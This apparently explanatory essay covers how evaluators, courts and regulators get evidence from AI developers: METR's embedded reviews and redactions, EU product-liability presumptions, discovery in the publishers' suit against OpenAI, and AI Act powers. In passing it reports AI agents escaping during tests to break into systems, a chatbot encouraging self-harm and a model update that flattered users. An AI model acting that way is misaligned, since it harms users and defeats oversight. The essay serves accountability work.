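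Access on a company's terms hasn't stopped METR from criticising that company. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had already found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

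### Checking a conclusion without its evidence

In the November assessment, METR asked how much of the speed-up was due to AI. Its guess is about 80%, with substantial uncertainty. If progress doubled from a rate of 1 to 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would have been about 1.2.

Readers can examine the doubling fairly well. METR's published estimate, based on a combined index of test scores, suggests that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. The public evidence therefore supports some acceleration, but a reader with only this evidence could reasonably believe it was much smaller than a doubling. Later models will provide another check, since their scores should keep rising quickly if METR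 is right.

The 80% is much harder to check. Test scores could also have risen faster because Anthropic bought more chips or hired more people. To separate these causes, a reader would need to know how much of each the company added and when. METR saw data on both, but Anthropic gives computing and training as examples of information too commercially sensitive to publish. Companies have the most reason to hide the figures that would help rule out this kind of confounding. An investigation of why a chatbot encouraged self-harm would probably run into the same problem.

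Mowshowitz (2026) discusses redactions to a METR report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). METR reported seeing no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but would accept them if the report could not be released otherwise.

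METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table shows readers what kind of evidence is missing and can help later evaluators decide what to ask for. But it doesn't let other experts interpret the redacted material themselves. METR writes that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both uncertain, so other experts might have interpreted it differently.

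Readers also have to judge how likely an evaluator would be to report bad news. Take two evaluators who each wrongly report a fault in 5% of sound systems. One reports 90% of real faults, while the other is afraid of losing access and reports only 50%. For a reader who starts out thinking a fault is as likely as not, their reports change the probability as follows:

| | Probability of a fault after an adverse report | Probability of a fault after a clean report |
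|---|---|---|
| Evaluator who reports 90% of faults | 95% | 10% |
| Evaluator who reports 50% of faults | 91% | 34% |

If an evaluator depends on the company it reviews, its adverse report is nearly as convincing as an independent evaluator's, but its favourable report is much less convincing. METR's criticisms of Anthropic therefore deserve more weight than a favourable review by a dependent evaluator, even if readers can't see the evidence for either.

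A veto has a similar effect on a whole set of reviews. If evaluators wrote 70 favourable reviews and 30 unfavourable ones, and companies quietly blocked half of the unfavourable ones, 82% of the published reviews would be favourable instead of 70%. Even if every published review were honest, someone who read them all would think the evaluators' findings were more favourable than they were.

### Reasons for the terms, and objections to them

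Developers have good reasons to want some control over publication. Anthropic says that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and it presents deep access for evaluators as a way to be accountable without publishing that information. The argument for redaction was unusually strong in the November assessment, because a detailed account of how Anthropic was speeding up AI research could have helped other companies do the same. That acceleration was the source of the risk METR was assessing.

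*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This makes sense for a flaw like EchoLeak, since publishing the details before Microsoft had repaired Copilot would have shown attackers how to steal data. But a repair also changes the system that did the damage. A contract that allows such a delay should set an end date and require the company to preserve the original version so that others can reproduce the finding.

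Critics of the OpenAI agreements mostly object to their narrow scope. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

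Gyges made a more basic objection a month before Anthropic announced METR's new access, arguing that the comparison with bank supervisors is misleading because Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has there. METR also acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic has since given up any veto over the team's conclusions. That protects each report but doesn't oblige the company to keep the team.

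METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which any company could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected its judgement. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment.

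METR stands by its conclusions and thinks the pilot was worth doing because the companies shared more and interfered less than in earlier evaluations. The companies could not block the report, whereas some previous arrangements had required METR to submit its work for approval. Disclosure of redactions has improved since then. In the pilot, METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some interesting supporting details were removed without notice. The November assessment describes every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

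Apollo Research likewise regards the right to explain its limits publicly as essential. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight when making decisions. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat, according to EconoTimes.

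### What employees can tell an evaluator

Some of the information an evaluator needs about a design cause may exist only in people's memories. OpenAI lets Apollo Research talk to employees on an approved list, and Apollo can ask for access to more people. If anyone else contacts Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer who isn't on the list therefore couldn't report to Apollo that a manager had ignored a warning without OpenAI knowing.

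Employees may be especially cautious because of a dispute the month before. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute this, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

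The public accounts don't settle who is right. But even if the three did break the rules, colleagues who aren't sure what the rules allowed may now tell evaluators less. Anthropic's agreement for METR to investigate its four break-ins addresses this by letting employees share confidential information with the investigators. People on OpenAI's approved list at least know that they may talk. In a case like the flattering GPT-4o update, though, an evaluator would most want to hear from the testers who thought the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI would decide whether they were on the list.

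## What courts and regulators can do when access is refused

The injured man's family has no contract with the developer and no right to interview its staff. According to Brundage and colleagues, outsiders who see a company's non-public information usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public. Someone the chatbot has harmed has little to offer in such a negotiation. One position is therefore that access shouldn't depend on the developer's consent, and that the law should force developers to hand over evidence or let courts hold its absence against them.

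The EU's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), does both. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that reach the EU market from 9 December 2026. Each member state has to put the Directive into its own law. By August 2026, Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had done so and at least eight other countries had published bills, according to an updated article by the law firm Covington (2025).

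### A chatbot claim under EU product law

Suppose the injured man lives in the EU and his chatbot came out in January 2027. He has to prove that he suffered damage, that the chatbot was defective, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires.

The developer might first argue that words, rather than a product, harmed the man. The Directive's preamble counts software as a product but excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book. The man could reply that the chatbot composes its answers as it runs, so a harmful answer is a defect in the software. The Directive is too new for any court to have settled this question.

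To get evidence under Article 9, he must first present enough facts to make his claim plausible. His transcript, his medical records and an expert's replays of his last conversation from an ordinary account would probably be enough. The court must then order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate. He could reasonably ask for the log of that night, the version identifier, the safeguard's records and the developer's own tests for this kind of reply. A request for the entire training set would probably fail.

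The court can protect trade secrets by limiting who reads the documents or attends the hearings. The developer can also use Article 9 to ask for the man's evidence, such as messages in which he spoke of suicide before he used the chatbot.

A judge may struggle to interpret raw logs, so the court can require the developer to present them in an understandable form. According to the preamble, a developer may have to compile its existing records into new documents, such as a table of every conversation in which the safeguard fired. Covington reports that Denmark's bill expressly lets courts order such new documents, while Finland's lets them decide only how a company presents the evidence it already has.

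What happens next depends on the developer's response. Article 10 contains several presumptions, all of which the developer can try to rebut:

| Situation | What the court presumes | What the man still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| The developer withholds evidence it had to disclose | The chatbot was defective | The defect caused his injury |
| The man establishes a defect | The defect caused his injury | Injuries like his are typical of this defect |
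| The developer discloses its evidence, but the case is still too complex to prove | A defect, a causal link, or both | Whatever he can't prove is at least likely |

A developer that refuses to hand over the log therefore doesn't automatically lose. The man still needs a causal link, and he can rely on the presumption in the second row only if the court has "established" a defect. The Directive doesn't specify whether a presumed defect counts as an established one. He would also need evidence that this kind of defect typically leads to self-harm. According to the preamble, courts should judge that mainly from similar cases, so evidence of general causation matters even in a lawsuit about one person.

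The third row matters most for AI. The preamble gives the example of a causal link that is too complex to prove because the claimant would have "to explain the inner workings of an AI system". The man doesn't have to explain those workings, or even why they make his case difficult.

Suppose the developer discloses everything. Reruns show a 90% probability that a switched-off safeguard caused the harmful reply, as in the earlier reconstruction. A psychiatrist puts the chance that the man would not have hurt himself without that reply at 60%. If the two estimates are independent, the probability that the missing safeguard caused the injury is

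0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54

or 54%. Many national courts ordinarily require a high degree of probability, and he would lose there. Under Article 10 he might win, because he only has to show that the causal link is likely, although the Directive doesn't attach a number to that word. Cen and Alur showed that the choice of presumption can decide the result of an audit, and here it could decide a lawsuit in the same way.

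The developer has to compensate the man in full even if an online forum also contributed to his injury. A court can reduce the sum if he was also at fault, but it would have to decide whether hurting himself while ill counts as fault. The developer also can't avoid liability by showing that the chatbot was safe at launch if a later update made it dangerous. This rule would have mattered in a case about the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users.

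The developer could avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The developer's internal tests would then be crucial evidence. Finland's bill doesn't allow this defence, but most of the other bills Covington describes do.

The Directive has a serious gap for logs because Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. If the developer routinely deleted the log after 30 days, it has nothing to disclose, and the man may not get the presumption of a defect. A court can also presume a defect if a product lacks a logging function the law requires. But the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires automatic logs only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and a general chatbot usually isn't one.

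### Harm before release

The Directive would not have helped Hugging Face, even if the attack had happened in 2027. Only individuals, not companies, can claim under it, and it doesn't cover property used only for work. A manufacturer is also exempt if it never put the product on the market, as OpenAI never did with the research model behind most of the attack.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume a causal link between a company's fault and an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 in a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 over whether to bring it back. Socialists and Greens want new liability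 rules, and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wants them to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules.

A regulator can get access under the AI Act, as described below, but the Act doesn't entitle the victim of an attack to compensation or to the attacker's logs.

### Inspecting OpenAI's data in a locked room

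US courts can order much more disclosure through discovery, the pretrial stage in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. The copyright lawsuits against OpenAI show that discovery works well against an AI developer.

In 2024, OpenAI agreed to let representatives of three authors, Sarah Silverman, Ta-Nehisi Coates and Paul Tremblay, examine its training data in a secure room at its San Francisco headquarters, on a computer without internet access. Futurism reports that OpenAI had never shown the data to an outsider before. A federal magistrate judge in California adopted the terms, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024).

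The New York Times and other publishers, who are suing in New York, got a similar room in San Francisco that autumn. Their lawyers and experts could use laptops supplied by OpenAI to search the training data for the publishers' articles. News Plaintiffs (2026), the publishers' joint request for sanctions against OpenAI, gives their account. They report nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and say OpenAI refused to install some of their software. In November 2024, OpenAI's engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of the laptops. The publishers then spent three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run itself.

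OpenAI told the court in September 2024 that it had no efficient way to search the data. The publishers say OpenAI had already searched for their articles by then, and that they confirmed this only when an OpenAI witness testified for a second time in April 2026. Most of that testimony is blacked out in the public version, so other people can't check the publishers' account. If it is accurate, the judge approved a slow and expensive inspection because nobody outside OpenAI knew what its tools could do.

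In a similar dispute over ChatGPT's logs, the publishers asked for 120 million conversations and settled for 20 million. OpenAI used an AI tool to remove personal details, and the tool made 19 billion redactions, more than 1,200 for each of the 15.4 million conversations the judge mentioned. She called this "mind boggling". The publishers also say that OpenAI replaced more than 1.7 million of the selected conversations, mostly because it had since deleted them.

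In March 2026, the judge ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million logs from before it added a filter to block copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These logs are useful for assessing cause because they can show how often the system copied articles without the filter.

The two sides still disagree about what the logs prove. In October 2026, OpenAI told the court that its expert had found 24 verbatim copies in the 20 million conversations and that the publishers' experts had found similarly low rates, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is 1.2 copies per million conversations. But OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). At the same rate, 20 billion logs would contain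 about 24,000 copies.

The publishers argue that the sample is skewed. The 1.7 million replacements make up nearly 9% of it. For the true rate to be double OpenAI's figure, the conversations that OpenAI replaced would have to contain copied text more than 12 times as often as the rest. The publishers' larger complaint is that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations, or compressed them into an unsearchable form, before anyone drew the sample. Nobody can calculate the effect without knowing what those conversations contained.

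*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in early November the publishers, who were asserting rights in 10.8 million works, were still waiting for a ruling on whether they could win without a trial. Court-ordered inspection had given their experts far more evidence than any query to ChatGPT could, but it had taken at least 14 motions and 11 hearings and had not produced a finding after almost three years. A family suing over one injury would need fewer records, but could seldom afford a dispute like this.

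The publishers want the court to find that the logs contained, or would have shown, substantial copying, and to forbid OpenAI from arguing otherwise. This resembles the presumption in Article 10, but US courts apply a stricter test when data has been lost. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the company meant to deprive its opponent of them. The rule also applies only to records that the company should have kept because it expected a lawsuit. The American rule therefore doesn't cover a log that a developer routinely deleted before anyone complained, and the European one probably doesn't either.

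### What the AI Act lets regulators demand

Regulators can act without waiting for a lawsuit. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and information from developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots. If the answers are inadequate, or the Commission suspects a serious risk across the EU, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. Article 92 doesn't mention weights, but its wording seems broad enough to allow white-box tests such as patching.

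The European Commission can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026.

Developers of the most capable models also have to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health that an AI system caused directly or indirectly. Under the voluntary code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic signed, developers should analyze the root cause, including the outputs that led to the harm, the inputs that produced them and any safeguard that failed. In the injured man's case, that analysis would contain most of what an investigator needs to know about the chatbot's replies.

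But the developer writes the report, and first has to recognise that its model played a part. A company that blames the man's injury entirely on his depression may never report it. The AI Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to tell the authorities after a serious incident before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, though lawmakers have delayed the requirements for high-risk systems. Under a similar rule for chatbots, a developer would have to tell the authorities before replacing the version that an investigator needs to test.

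The agent intrusions of 2026 are the first test of the Commission's powers, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, including whether the agents had attacked any organisations based in the EU. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

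The Commission's authority over these incidents is uncertain because the Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. In October, lawyers questioned whether the Act covers such failures. If it doesn't, the Commission can't use its powers of access, the strongest of any regulator in Europe, to investigate the year's best-documented AI incidents.

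Outsiders might not learn much even from a successful investigation, because the Commission has to protect trade secrets. But the investigation could still help injured people. Under Article 10 of the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. If the Commission found such a breach, a claimant could use the finding without seeing the model.

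### Three US state laws

The US state laws on advanced AI are weaker on access, because neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act lets an outsider examine a model or a log. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for these reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

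California's law also mainly covers catastrophes, such as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so one user's self-harm would probably not count as a critical safety incident. An incident report can be a short description with no analysis of the cause. The law does protect some employees who warn the authorities about serious dangers, so an engineer who knew why a model had become dangerous could safely tell them.

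Illinois's SB 315 goes further and will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors will need to see some internal records. But a yearly audit is a poor substitute for investigating a particular injury, and it gives the injured person no access.

### An air-crash investigator for AI

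The commenter who criticised the terms of the Hugging Face investigation wanted investigators to have the same access as the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). After a plane crash, the board's staff can enter the site, take the wreckage and flight recorders, copy company records, order tests and issue subpoenas. They also decide what to investigate and what to publish.

An AI board with those powers could have investigated much more of the Hugging Face attack. The actual investigators had no right to obtain the training records or rerun the deactivated research model, but the board could have ordered OpenAI to allow both.

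The NTSB doesn't employ experts on every part of every aircraft, so it uses the party system. It invites the manufacturer, the airline and others with technical knowledge to send engineers, who examine the evidence under its direction. Lawyers, insurers and people representing victims can't take part. A board investigating harm involving AI would need similar help, since few people outside a developer know how its training code or logging works.

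A company's engineers may steer investigators towards someone else's mistake. But a company in the party system can't limit the scope of the investigation or veto the report, and the board can remove the company from the investigation. In 2018, the NTSB removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, for publishing information about the crash before the board had checked it. The investigation went ahead, and because the board doesn't have to divide the blame, its 2020 report could set out several causes: Tesla's Autopilot had steered the car into a barrier, the driver hadn't reacted, probably because he was distracted by a game on his phone, and Autopilot had done too little to check whether he was paying attention.

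The board doesn't fine anyone or decide who should pay. US law bars lawyers from using its conclusions about probable cause in a lawsuit for damages, though they can use its investigators' factual findings. This should make companies and employees more willing to explain what went wrong. But the injured person's family, who would get a reliable account of the facts, couldn't show a jury the board's opinion on what caused the injury, which is what they most need to prove.

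The accident-investigation model suits some AI harms better than others. A plane crash is obvious, and the law requires airliners to carry recorders designed to survive it. A break-in by AI agents is similar, provided the developer keeps logs. But nobody may realise that a chatbot contributed to a suicide until a relative opens the conversation months later, and the developer's log may be gone by then. An AI board would therefore need a rule about how long developers must keep records. It could investigate only a few of the many possible cases, and might look for groups of similar injuries instead of waiting for a single dramatic event.

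Air-crash investigation rules also suggest a way to protect privacy. The NTSB can't publish cockpit voice recordings, but it does publish transcripts of the relevant parts. A board investigating harm involving AI could read a whole chat log and publish only the messages relevant to the cause of the harm.

Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors carry out reviews after serious incidents. These reviews would be quicker to arrange than a new public board, because the auditors would already know the company. But unless the law requires a review, the company could still refuse it or limit its scope.

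### Liability without an explanation

A drawback of the legal presumption in Article 10 is that it assigns liability without establishing what caused the harm. If the developer withholds the log and the court presumes a defect, the man may receive compensation without anyone learning whether the safeguard failed, the model had learned to flatter him, or the chatbot had nothing to do with his injury. The developer may then fix the wrong problem or make no repairs at all.

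The EU argues that a presumption gives companies a reason to disclose. A developer whose log shows that the chatbot told the man to call a helpline will want the court to see it. Under that rule, developers whose records would hurt them have the most reason to withhold them, so a court can reasonably treat withholding as evidence. Missing evidence also has to count against one side, and a developer can keep better records far more easily than a user can.

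A developer that deletes logs to protect its users' privacy may be unable to rebut a false presumption, so it has a reason to store more private conversations for longer. When the court in the publishers' case ordered OpenAI to stop deleting logs, OpenAI (2025) objected that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users. Lawmakers could reduce the conflict between protecting privacy and preserving evidence by setting a fixed storage period and not penalising developers for deleting logs after it ends.

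The other difficulty is that a developer may find it cheaper to accept the presumption than to reveal the cause. Suppose the man's claim is worth €2 million and 40 other users have similar injuries. If the log proved a defect in the chatbot, all 41 could use that proof, and the developer might have to pay €82 million. If the developer withholds the log and loses only the man's case, it pays €2 million, and the others may never learn that they have a claim. If a regulator or investigator could demand the same log, the developer would lose most of the advantage of withholding it, because paying the one person who sued would no longer keep the defect secret.
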